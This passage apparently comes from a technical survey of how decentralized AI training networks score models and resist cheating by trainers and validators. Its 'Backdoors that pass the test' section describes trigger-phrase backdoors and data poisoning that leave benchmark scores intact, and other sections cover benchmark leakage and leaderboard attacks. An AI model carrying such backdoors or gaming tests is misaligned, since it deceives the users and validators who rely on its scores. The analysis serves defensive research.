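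*AIArena* (Wang, Sun et al., 2025) describes a platform where validators run the models on their own machines and the blockchain handles only stakes, scores and payments. The task's creator gives validators a test set, and they score new submissions every day. They use a different test set for the final scoring, which makes it harder for trainers to exploit the first one. In the last phase, any validator can challenge a model they suspect is stolen. Between April and December 2024, 603 training nodes and 1,051 validators took part, and the trainers produced 18,656 models for 16 tasks. Validators submitted about 2.2 million scores, or roughly 119 per model. AIArena ran on a test network, so the trial is weak evidence of how participants would behave with real money at stake.

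### How many examples are enough?

A test score is an estimate, because another random set of examples would give a slightly different one. If a model answers a share $p$ of all possible questions correctly, the standard error of its score on $n$ randomly drawn questions is

$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$

and the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ about 95 percent of the time. For a model with 80 percent accuracy and a test of 1,000 examples, the standard error is 1.26 points and the margin is about 2.5 points either way. To halve the margin, the validator needs four times as many examples.

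This formula is an approximation, and it depends on the true accuracy, which the validator doesn't know. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for any accuracy and any number of examples:

$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured accuracy and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the validator will accept. To be 95 percent confident that the error is at most one percentage point, the validator sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives $n = \ln(40) / (2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 examples.

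| Test examples | Margin for a model with 80% accuracy (approximate formula) | Margin for any model (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.5 points | 30.4 points |
| 100 | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 18,400 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Kurtulmus and Daniel illustrate their contract with a dataset of 100 examples in 20 groups. With the usual split, the test set would have only 20 examples. If two models had true accuracies of 80 and 70 percent and made unrelated mistakes, the worse model would score higher nearly one time in five.

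The margin also affects whether a validator accepts a claim. Suppose a trainer claims 80 percent accuracy, and the validator tests the model on 1,000 examples and rejects any score below 77.5 percent. An honest trainer would fail about 2.5 percent of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 75 percent would pass about 3 percent of the time, but one with 77.5 percent would pass half the time. A validator who wants to catch shortfalls that small needs a larger test.

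Validators need more test examples to judge a contest than to check a single claim, because any of the entrants might get lucky. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 33,400 examples are enough to estimate the accuracy of 20 models, with 95 percent confidence that every estimate is within one percentage point. For the 128 training nodes in one of AIArena's text-to-SQL tasks, which involved turning questions into database queries, the figure is about 42,700.

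A validator who only needs to know which of two models is better can use far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. Suppose one model is 81 percent accurate and the other 80 percent, and they differ on 5 percent of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. About 1,900 shared questions would reduce the margin of error on the difference to one point. If each model were tested on its own random questions, each would need about 12,000.

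Adding validators doesn't reduce the margin of error if they all use the same examples. AIArena gives validators the task creator's test set, so the scores from the 391 validators in the text-to-SQL task largely repeat one measurement. Having many validators protects against one who lies or makes a mistake, but it would reduce sampling error only if each validator drew separate examples. Ten validators with 1,000 separate examples each would have 10,000 in total, and the margin at 80 percent accuracy would fall to 0.8 points.

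AIArena mostly ranks language models by loss. Hoeffding's inequality does not directly give a margin of error for loss, because it needs scores with a fixed range and loss has no upper limit: a model can give the correct word a probability close to zero. Validators would have to estimate the margin from how much the loss varies between examples. The three best text-to-SQL models had losses of 0.080, 0.084 and 0.085, clearly better than the best comparison model's 0.322. But Wang and colleagues give no margins of error that would show whether the order of the three was due to chance. The order matters to the trainers because their pay depends on their rank.

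### What to measure

Accuracy can be a poor measure when the cases that matter are rare. If ten of every 1,000 transactions are fraudulent, a model that never raises an alarm is 99 percent accurate. Two other measures reveal the problem. Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$

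A model that flags every transaction has perfect recall and a precision of 1 percent, so its F1 score is only about 2 percent.

*On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses these measures to decide whether to accept updates to a model that detects attacks on blockchain-based financial programs. Anyone can propose an update by depositing a stake. Under the paper's Proof-of-Improvement rule, a contract scores the current and updated models on a public test set stored on the blockchain. It accepts the update only if at least one of accuracy, precision, recall and F1 rises and none falls. Successful proposers get their stake back with a reward that depends on the size of the gain, and the others lose their stake. Participants with a stake can also vote to change the test set or to undo an accepted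 update that turns out to be harmful.

The rule stops a proposer from increasing recall just by raising more alarms, but it can also block useful updates. Suppose the current model catches 95 attacks and raises five false alarms. An update that catches nine more attacks and adds one false alarm would lower precision from 95 percent to 94.5 percent, so the contract would reject it.

The rule sets no minimum gain, so it can accept an update that improves the score by luck. If an update changes ten answers and each change is as likely to be right as wrong, accuracy rises 38 percent of the time. The conditions on the other measures make acceptance less likely than that. But the test set is public, so a proposer can try many updates privately and submit only one that passes.

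Alhaidari and colleagues collected 298 real attacks and ran the system on local copies of blockchain networks. Their best model caught over 97 percent of unseen attacks and had an F1 score of 82 percent. These figures imply a precision of about 71 percent, so nearly three in ten alarms were false. A user who saw only the 97 percent figure would expect far fewer false alarms.

The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of measure. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on a language model trained further on biomedical text. The model's loss on unseen biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99, but its loss on the kind of text it was first trained on rose from 1.19 to 1.63. A validator who tested only biomedical text would report a clear improvement. A client who also needs the model for general work should have the validator test both kinds of text.

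### When some validators lie

Open networks usually weight each validator's score by its stake, because otherwise one person could register a thousand validators and outvote everyone else. AIArena takes the weighted average, which is easy to distort. Suppose honest validators hold 80 percent of the stake and give model A 0.80 and model B 0.83. A dishonest validator with the other 20 percent gives A a perfect 1 and B a 0. The averages are then 0.84 for A and 0.66 for B, so A wins even though the honest validators scored B higher.

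AIArena discourages this by paying validators less the further their score is from the average. If validator $j$ has stake $s_j$ and its score for a model is $\Delta_j$ away from the average, its share of the pay for scoring that model is

$\frac{e^{-\lambda \Delta_j} s_j^{\alpha}}{\sum_k e^{-\lambda \Delta_k} s_k^{\alpha}}$

where $\lambda$ sets how steeply pay falls with distance and $\alpha$ how much the stake counts. In the example, honest validators are 0.17 from the average for model B, and the dishonest one is 0.66 away and earns less for its stake. The penalty works only if it exceeds what the dishonest validator gains from the false result, and a validator who secretly owns model A might gain much more.

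A stake-weighted median removes the distortion. The median is the score with half of the stake on either side, so in the example it stays at 0.80 for A and 0.83 for B whatever the dishonest validator reports. But when all validators are honest and draw their own test examples, the median is noisier than the average, and matching the average's precision takes about 57 percent more validators.

Bittensor uses a version of the median. Its validators turn their scores into weights, which here means the share of the reward that each trainer should get. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* page defines a benchmark for each trainer $j$:

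$\overline{W}_j = \max \left\{ w : \sum_i S_i \, [W_{ij} \ge w] \ge \kappa \right\}$

$S_i$ is validator $i$'s share of the stake, $W_{ij}$ is the weight it proposes for trainer $j$, and the square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The benchmark is thus the highest weight supported by validators who together hold at least a share $\kappa$ of the stake (one half by default). The network cuts every higher weight down to the benchmark.

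Suppose four validators with 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent of the stake propose weights of 10, 12, 30 and 50 percent for the same trainer. Validators holding 35 percent of the stake support a weight of at least 30 percent, while those holding 60 percent support at least 12 percent. The benchmark is therefore 12 percent, and the network lowers the two highest proposals to that level. Neither the trainer nor the validators earn anything for the excess.

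Cutting high weights doesn't help a trainer whose score is unfairly low, so validators who score an honest trainer below the benchmark lose some of their own reward. Bittensor acknowledges that these safeguards depend on honest validators holding most of the stake. In the example, if the largest validator also proposed 30 percent, the benchmark would rise from 12 to 30 percent.

### Scoring contributors during training

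When strangers train one model together, validators have to score each contributor's update before it goes into the shared copy. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a method called Gauntlet, which they developed for Templar, a Bittensor network. A validator measures the loss of the shared model on some randomly chosen training data, applies one contributor's update, and measures the loss again:

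$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta \Delta_p, D)$

Here $\theta$ is the shared weights, $\Delta_p$ the update from contributor $p$, $D$ the random data and $\beta$ a step size. If the loss falls from 2.300 to 2.297, the contributor scores 0.003. A harmful update gets a negative score. The validator sets $\beta$ below the learning rate because a single contributor's update is noisier than the combined one, and large steps produced inconsistent rankings.

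The validator doesn't compute gradients or repeat the contributor's training, so contributors can change their settings or train on more data than the standard script uses. They earn more if their updates improve. Replay would reject these updates because they don't match the prescribed computation.

The scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a contributor who does the same thing each time. Rankings within a round are more reliable, so the validator compares a few contributors per round and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. In a simulation, a contributor who trained on 800,000 tokens per round soon had a higher rating than one who trained on 400,000. The rating of another contributor, who had fallen three rounds behind, dropped quickly.

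Contributors can see each other's updates, so one could copy a good update and send it in as new work. To prevent this, the validator assigns each contributor different data for the round. An update should reduce the loss more on the data it came from than on random data, and the validator keeps a running average of which reduction was larger:

$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma \mu_p + (1-\gamma) \, \text{sign}(\text{LossScore}_p^{\text{assigned}} - \text{LossScore}_p^{\text{random}})$

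The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the average changes. An honest contributor's $\mu_p$ becomes positive over time. A copied update has no special advantage on the copier's assigned data, so the copier's $\mu_p$ stays near zero. The final score is $\mu_p$ multiplied by the rating, so the copier's score is very low even if the copied update was excellent.

In the team's live run, validators could score only five contributors per round this way, but they covered more with quicker checks. They confirmed that each update had arrived on time and in the right format, and compared a few of the contributor's weights with their own to see whether the two copies of the model still matched. Each failed check cut $\mu_p$ by a quarter of its current value. The shared model then used updates from the 15 contributors with the highest scores.

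A harmful update could still get in before the validator had scored it, so Lidin and colleagues scaled all updates to the same size to prevent anyone from overwhelming the others with one large update. They acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scores don't detect. A planted backdoor, for example, might have almost no effect on the loss for ordinary text.

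The run, which anyone could join, trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. The table compares this model's accuracy on three benchmarks with that of a model the team trained in the ordinary way for the same number of steps.

| Benchmark | Templar's open run | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 59.2% | 58.9% |

These differences are too small to mean much on tests with a few thousand questions. The comparison also doesn't show whether the open run used its computing power efficiently, because its contributors chose how much data to process. The team estimates that the contributors used 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for ordinary training.

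Lidin and colleagues later used Gauntlet to train Covenant-72B. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of these updates went into the model. The team limited each round to 20 contributors and kept some in reserve, so the share of updates left out, about a third, does not measure cheating. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run.

The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model of similar size. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6 percent against Llama 2's 84.3. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, with different data and training methods. The results are good evidence that an open run with this kind of scoring can produce a competent large model. They show little about how many attacks the scoring stopped, because the team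 had no comparable run without it.

Templar also depended on a few powerful participants. To keep the system simple, the validator with the most stake published the list of selected contributors and the official checkpoints. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced it was leaving Bittensor and alleged that Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder and a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, had suspended its payments. Steeves replied that he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

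### Proving a score without revealing the weights

In all of these systems, validators need the model's weights or updates to compute a score. Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, lets a trainer keep the weights secret and prove the score with a zero-knowledge proof. The procedure puts the commitment before the test:

1. The auditor chooses the measure, such as the loss on unseen text, and the range of scores that it will accept.
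2. The trainer turns the model's design and the measure into a circuit, then commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on them and proves that the resulting score is correct.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts the claim if the score is within the range.

The auditor learns the score but nothing else about the weights. The same circuit, with a different final step, can compare the model's loss on text from two groups of people to check for bias, or test how the model responds to harmful requests.

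The proof covers only running the finished model, so proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. On one A100 processor, Liang and colleagues reported proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second, and for the smaller models it takes up 17 to 20 megabytes. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a much smaller model.

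The trainer also has to commit to the weights, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the same rate it would take about half an hour for 13 billion weights. The trainer can reuse this commitment in later audits.

These times are estimates for the main operations in a language model, and nobody has timed a complete proof for a real model. Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation separately on artificial data of the right size, then added up the times, weighted by how often each model uses the operation. They estimated some of these times from measurements at other sizes. The proof also applies to a fixed-point copy of the model, which could score slightly differently from the original.

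Each estimate is for a single 512-token sequence, which is a very small test. At 50 seconds each, 1,000 proofs would take about 14 hours on one processor, and 18,400 would take more than ten days. Proofs can run in parallel on several processors, and combining sequences might save some work. A test based on loss may need fewer sequences, because the model predicts hundreds of tokens in each one. But predictions within the same text are related, so 500 of them give less information than 500 from separate texts.

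The proof leaves out the gradient calculations, the optimizer and the training data, so it supports the claim about the model's quality but not claims about how the model was trained. A stolen model would pass as easily as an honestly trained one. The auditor also has to decide in advance which scores to accept, and for a new task this requires separate examples to establish what a good model achieves.

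A passing proof applies only to the weights the trainer committed to. If customers can reach the model only through the trainer's website, the trainer could pass the audit with one model and then serve another that costs less to run. To rule this out, the trainer would have to prove that individual answers came from the committed weights. Systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT are designed to produce such proofs.

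## Can a quality test be cheated?

A test score measures a model's ability only if the model was not trained on the answers. This can't be assumed for public benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that training datasets are often so large that developers can't be sure what they contain. Test questions can therefore get in by accident, and a trainer who wants a better score can add them on purpose.

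### Leaked test questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage in four recent base models, which have completed the first and largest stage of training but have not been fine-tuned. After answering a test question, a base model tends to write more questions in the same format. The researchers let the models continue and compared the output with the rest of the test set. Some models wrote out later questions word for word, with the right answers, although none of this text was in their input. One reproduced a typing error, "examble", from HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

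The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any answer options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), share leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
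| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score as measured | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE, made by Baidu, fell from first place to last. Its adjusted average penalises memorisation but doesn't estimate ability, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. The method can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, yet only 6.1 percent of it counted as leaked for ERNIE, presumably because the reference answers differ. A model that had memorised reworded copies of a test would not be penalised.

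Leaks can also affect agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps on a computer. Following an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, the researchers checked whether Kimi K3.1 Pro knew grading rules that its instructions left out. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Musicians know the usual ranges, so this case alone proves little. A comparison with the previous version gives stronger evidence, because an AI judge found such rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on nine of 63 tasks and in Kimi K3's work on only one.

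Small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Some of that drop may be because the changed tasks were harder.

Validators can avoid leaked questions by using new ones. ORO's *How we stop miners from abusing our incentive mechanism* describes a network for AI shopping agents that uses public problems only as a qualifying round. Agents that pass then face hidden problems of the same kind, with different products and constraints, so memorised answers don't help. This fails if somebody with access to the hidden problems leaks them.

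Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024) describes a Bittensor network that draws its test text at random from a huge public collection each time it scores the models. Trainers know which collection it is. They can't practically memorise it, but they can train their models on it alone.

### The best of many tries

A hidden test set also wears out if trainers can keep submitting models to it. Suppose a trainer has many models that are all exactly 80 percent accurate and make unrelated mistakes, and a validator tests each one on the same 1,000 questions. If the trainer reports only the best score, it looks better the more models the trainer tries:

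| Models submitted | Expected best score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 80% |

A trainer who learns from each score can do much better. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests such as those on Kaggle, a website where participants submit answers to questions and the organiser keeps the correct answers secret. The attacker submits random guesses to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept submission agrees with the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

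With 4,000 secret answers, the best of 1,000 random submissions would score about 52.6 percent. By a rough calculation, the majority vote would score about 61 percent, although its accuracy on new questions would still be 50 percent. Blum and Hardt prove that the error from this attack grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of test questions.

The Ladder, a method for scoring competition entries, announces a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the participant's lowest error rate so far is 20 percent. A submission with an error rate of 19.4 percent gets a score of 20 percent, and one with 18.7 percent gets 19 percent, because the Ladder also rounds to the margin. An error rate can fall by a full point only about 100 times, so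 the participant sees at most about 100 new scores, however many models they submit.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by only about a quarter, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack can grow tenfold. But halving the limit takes eight times as many test questions.

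A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically from how much two submissions differ. If a new model and the previous best disagree on 5 percent of 4,000 questions, the new one must answer over 14 more questions correctly, a margin of about 0.35 percentage points. An honest trainer with a smaller improvement gets no credit for it.

In simulations, this version withstood the attack. Blum and Hardt also ran it on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, where it changed the top ten only slightly. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows mainly that the Ladder does no harm. They also tested whether the other top-ten submissions differed from the winner. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only those in eighth and ninth place differed significantly. A network that pays by exact rank may therefore be paying for differences that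 are due to chance.

The Ladder's limit applies to each account, and one person can open many. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require ten times as many as one. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each participant, which removes the need to assume that nobody has a second account.

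Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The validator compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out test set. If the two are close, the trainer learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, which suggests overfitting, the trainer gets a score with random noise added.

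The number of checks this method allows grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of overfitted models stays within a limit that grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out this limit. It matters most against a cheat, who may overfit on purpose to reach the limit, so that the validator needs fresh data. The validator must also have the training data, which many trainers keep private.

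Both methods assume that the organiser controls who can submit and how often. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites Singh and colleagues' 2025 finding that OpenAI, Meta and Google could game the rankings on chatbot arenas, sites where users vote between two models' answers, by testing several variants.

### Copied models

A quality test can't show who trained a model. On the pretraining network that Macrocosmos describes, every entry was public, so anyone could download the leading model, change a few weights and enter it as their own.

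The network therefore requires each trainer to record a hash of the model on the blockchain and gives the earlier entry an advantage. In a comparison on one batch of text, the older model wins if

$(1 - \epsilon) \, L_{\text{old}} < L_{\text{new}}$

where $L$ is perplexity and $\epsilon$ was 0.5 percent in 2024. If the older model has a perplexity of 8.60, the newer one must get below 8.557. A slightly altered copy almost never does, and since the best model took more than 95 percent of the trainers' reward, the copier would earn almost nothing. The Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Validating Setup Guide* describes a similar rule, which deliberately skews comparisons according to when trainers submitted their models.

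The rule still lets a copier train the leading model a little further and take the whole reward for a 0.5 percent improvement. Macrocosmos allows this on purpose so that trainers build on each other's work. A distilled model, trained to imitate another model's answers, has new weights and a new hash, so the hash can't link it to its source. Settling who did the training requires a dated training record.

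The margin also gave leading trainers a reason to hoard better models, since publishing them brought no extra reward. Some waited until a rival caught up. Macrocosmos tried a smaller margin of 0.1 percent and planned one that shrinks over time. A year later, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) still listed hoarding among the network's core problems and proposed a system in which participants train one model together.

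Macrocosmos also describes two ways a trainer can sabotage a published model without hurting its score much, so a test that only runs the model would miss them. One is to shrink the weights just before a layer that rescales its input. The model's answers hardly change, but the gradients on those weights become so small that nobody can train them further. The other is to greatly enlarge weights that the model rarely uses, which makes later training unstable.

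### Validators who copy or collude

Scoring takes computing power, and some validators skip the work. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor had 128 active subnets (separate networks with their own tasks) in March 2026, and validators as a group receive 41 percent of each subnet's rewards, the same share as trainers. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation that developed the network, reports that some validators were copying others' published scores and earning as much as honest validators, or more.

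Validators can earn more by copying others' scores than by honest work because Bittensor rewards them for agreeing with the stake-weighted median. An honest validator's scores differ from the median a little by chance, while a copier can calculate the median from the public scores and submit exactly that.

Bittensor hides validators' scores until copying them is no longer useful. In the 2024 design, each validator publishes a commitment to its scores and reveals them later. A newer version, which Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates to December 2024, encrypts the scores for a set period. According to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* page, new subnets now hide scores by default, and the blockchain rejects unhidden scores where the setting is on.

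Opentensor simulated the remedy with historical data from 30 subnets. It added an artificial validator that held 5 percent of the stake and always submitted the latest public consensus. On 20 subnets, hiding the scores for 1.2 to 22.8 hours was enough to push the copier's earnings per unit of stake below the median validator's. On the other ten, no delay Opentensor tried, up to about a day, was enough.

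On all 30, the copier earned at least as much as it would have by handing its stake to an honest validator and paying the usual 18 percent commission. The comparison leaves out the cost of scoring, which the copier avoids, so copying was probably more attractive than these figures suggest. Longer delays also hurt new trainers, who have to wait longer for recognition and may lose their place on the network before they get it.

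Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that hiding scores fails when the rankings barely change, because old scores remain accurate. This is a serious limitation for contests between finished models, where the same entry may lead for weeks.

For tasks with no correct answer, Opentensor suggests a method called peer prediction. It pays two validators according to how much they agree about the same piece of work, minus how much they agree about unrelated pieces. Two validators who rate everything "good" without looking agree fully in both cases and earn nothing. Opentensor had not tried this on the network.

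Collusion is harder to stop than copying because the colluding validators can hold most of the stake. *BitTensor* (2020), the network's original design, considered a "cabal" of participants who reward each other without scoring accurately. Its defence, like the present rules, assumes that honest participants hold more stake than the cabal. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined data from all 64 subnets active up to February 2025 and found that in more than half of them, fewer than 1 percent of the wallets held a majority of the stake.

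Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which runs a rival network, and they measured how few wallets would need to collude, not whether any did. Many of the wallets belong to trainers, who need little stake, so the percentage overstates the concentration among validators. Their data also ends just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Still, the scoring depends on an honest majority, and the figures are a warning that this majority may consist of a handful of owners.

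They also found that trainers' rewards followed their stake more closely than their performance. This is weaker evidence of unfair pay than it sounds, because the performance measure is itself a score from validators, and trainers who earn more have more to stake.

Other networks have the same weakness. A security report submitted to CodeHawks (2024), a site that organises code audits, described how a small group of validators on Dria's Swan network could lower the scores of honest participants and inflate those of their own. The report demonstrated the flaw but did not document an actual theft.

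Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet, but a large holder could probably get round this by splitting it between several wallets. Opentensor suggests, as future work, occasionally giving validators work whose correct score is already known, with fines large enough to make up for the tests that dishonest validators escape. Comparing validators helps only if they score independently. On its joint-training subnet, Macrocosmos pools the validators' scores and gives every validator the combined result, so their agreement is guaranteed and provides no extra evidence.

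### Backdoors that pass the test

A model can also earn its score honestly and still contain a backdoor. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) fine-tunes a small language model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user on training examples that contain the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The finished model accepts the wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase appears, but otherwise answers about 88 percent of questions correctly, the same as before.

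A validator would have to guess the trigger phrase to find the backdoor by testing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion two-word phrases.

A trainer needs very little poisoned data to do this, even in a larger model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, after 142,000 training steps. They trained it on poisoned batches for five steps and on clean data for another 995. Its scores on standard benchmarks were not significantly different from the original's.

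*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in the data for the first stage of training and then put the models through the usual later stages. On ordinary prompts, the finished models never produced the hidden behaviour and performed as well as clean models, so a validator's ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoors. However, the backdoors did not always work. When one test put a rare string at random positions in the prompt, a model with 4 billion weights produced the hidden behaviour in 12.5 percent of attempts.

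Inspecting a model's weights is more promising than asking it more questions. In the November 2026 work on the "Quartz ledger" example, the trigger could still be read from the weights after fine-tuning. Inspection requires access to the weights, so it doesn't help a customer who can only send prompts. It also can't rule out every backdoor, given the theoretical result that a trainer can plant one that no efficient test detects.

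### What one number leaves out

Even when trainers and validators are honest, a score reflects only what the test measures. Macrocosmos compared its best entry of about 7 billion weights with two well-known models of similar size. Validators had scored the entry on FineWeb Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better, on that collection and two others.

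| Model | FineWeb Edu (used for scoring) | WikiText | Falcon RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrocosmos' best entry | 8.59 | 7.08 | 13.65 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.94 | 6.56 | 11.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.18 | 4.93 | 9.11 |

The entry beat Falcon-7B on the collection of text that earned the reward and lost to it on the other two. Macrocosmos concluded that its models matched Falcon-7B on every benchmark, which is inconsistent with its own figures. Perplexity depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens, but that probably doesn't explain why the ranking changes from one collection to another. Macrocosmos acknowledges that trainers had no incentive to use data other than the rewarded text, and it planned to add tests of coding and mathematics.

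## When does a challenge period deter cheating?

Validators who score every model do a lot of unnecessary work when trainers are honest. Optimistic verification avoids most of it by accepting a claim unless somebody disputes it within a fixed time, called the challenge period. This deters cheating only if somebody is likely to check and a trainer stands to lose more than cheating saves.

### The life of a posted claim

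Suppose a client offers 120 dollars for a fine-tuning job that costs an honest trainer 100 dollars in computing. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, and Shi and Joo (2025), in *Horus*, describe designs in which a claim goes through roughly these steps:

1. The client pays the 120 dollars into a contract on a blockchain, and the trainer deposits a stake there.
2. The trainer does the work and posts the result, with commitments to the evidence behind it.
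3. The challenge period opens. Anyone can repeat the work and dispute the result by depositing a stake of their own.
4. If nobody disputes the result in time, it becomes final. The contract pays the trainer and returns the stake.
5. If somebody does, a referee settles the dispute, for example by bisection. The losing side forfeits its stake, and part of it goes to the winner.

In Shi and Joo's proposal, the referee also deposits a stake, and anyone can challenge the ruling, which then goes to a new referee. The dispute ends when a result or a ruling goes unchallenged for a whole challenge period.

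### How long the claim must stay open

A challenger needs time to download the model and the data, repeat the computation and post the dispute. These steps are quick for a quality claim. A one-gigabit connection can download a model the size of Covenant-72B in about 20 minutes, and testing it on a few thousand examples should take hours at most.

Repeating the training takes far longer. A challenger who repeated the Open-1B run on an equivalent cluster would need about four weeks. A challenger with a single processor could replay 100 consecutive steps in about a day but would probably miss a small amount of tampering.

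Dishonest challengers can also use disputes to delay an honest trainer. Conway and colleagues calculate that a correct result becomes final within

$T_e + (m-1) \, T_d$

where $T_e$ is the time the computation takes, $T_d$ the longest time one dispute can take, and $m$ the number of checkers, all but one of whom may be malicious. If the parties have an hour to answer in each of 17 rounds of bisection, a dispute lasts up to 17 hours. With ten checkers, a ten-hour job could then take 163 hours to settle, almost a week. The stake that each challenger risks makes such delays expensive.

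*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) describes the same trade-off in rollups, systems that process a blockchain's transactions elsewhere and post the results. Users must wait to withdraw their money so that validators have time to check the results. In a training market, the client can't safely rely on the model until the period ends, and the trainer can't use the payment or the stake. At 10 percent interest a year, four weeks of waiting costs nearly 8 dollars for every 1,000 dollars in the contract.

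### How large the stake must be

Let $R$ be the payment, $D$ the stake, $c$ the cost of honest work, $c'$ the cost of cheating and $p$ the probability that somebody detects the cheating. An honest trainer earns $R - c$. A cheat keeps the payment with probability $1-p$ and loses the stake with probability $p$, so on average earns

$(1-p)R - pD - c'$

Honesty pays better when

$p(R + D) > c - c'$

The left side is the average loss from detection, and the right side is what cheating saves. If the trainer in the example can fake the job for 10 dollars, cheating saves 90. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the payment and stake together must exceed 1,800 dollars, so the stake must exceed 1,680. With a 50 percent chance, a stake above 60 dollars is enough. Above 75 percent, the threat of losing the payment is enough, and no stake is needed.

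Su and colleagues add two terms for outsourced training. The first is the probability $\eta$ that verifiers wrongly reject honest work, which they set at 0.5 percent. The second is an outside gain $V$ that the trainer gets if the cheating succeeds, such as a bribe for planting a backdoor. The condition becomes

$(p - \eta)(R + D) > (c - c') + (1-p)V$

The table gives the smallest stake that makes honesty pay in the example.

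| Chance of detection | Simple condition | With 0.5% false rejections | With false rejections and an outside gain of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,380 | 5,880 | 71,213 |
| 5% | 1,680 | 1,880 | 22,991 |
| 20% | 330 | 342 | 4,444 |
| 50% | 60 | 62 | 1,072 |

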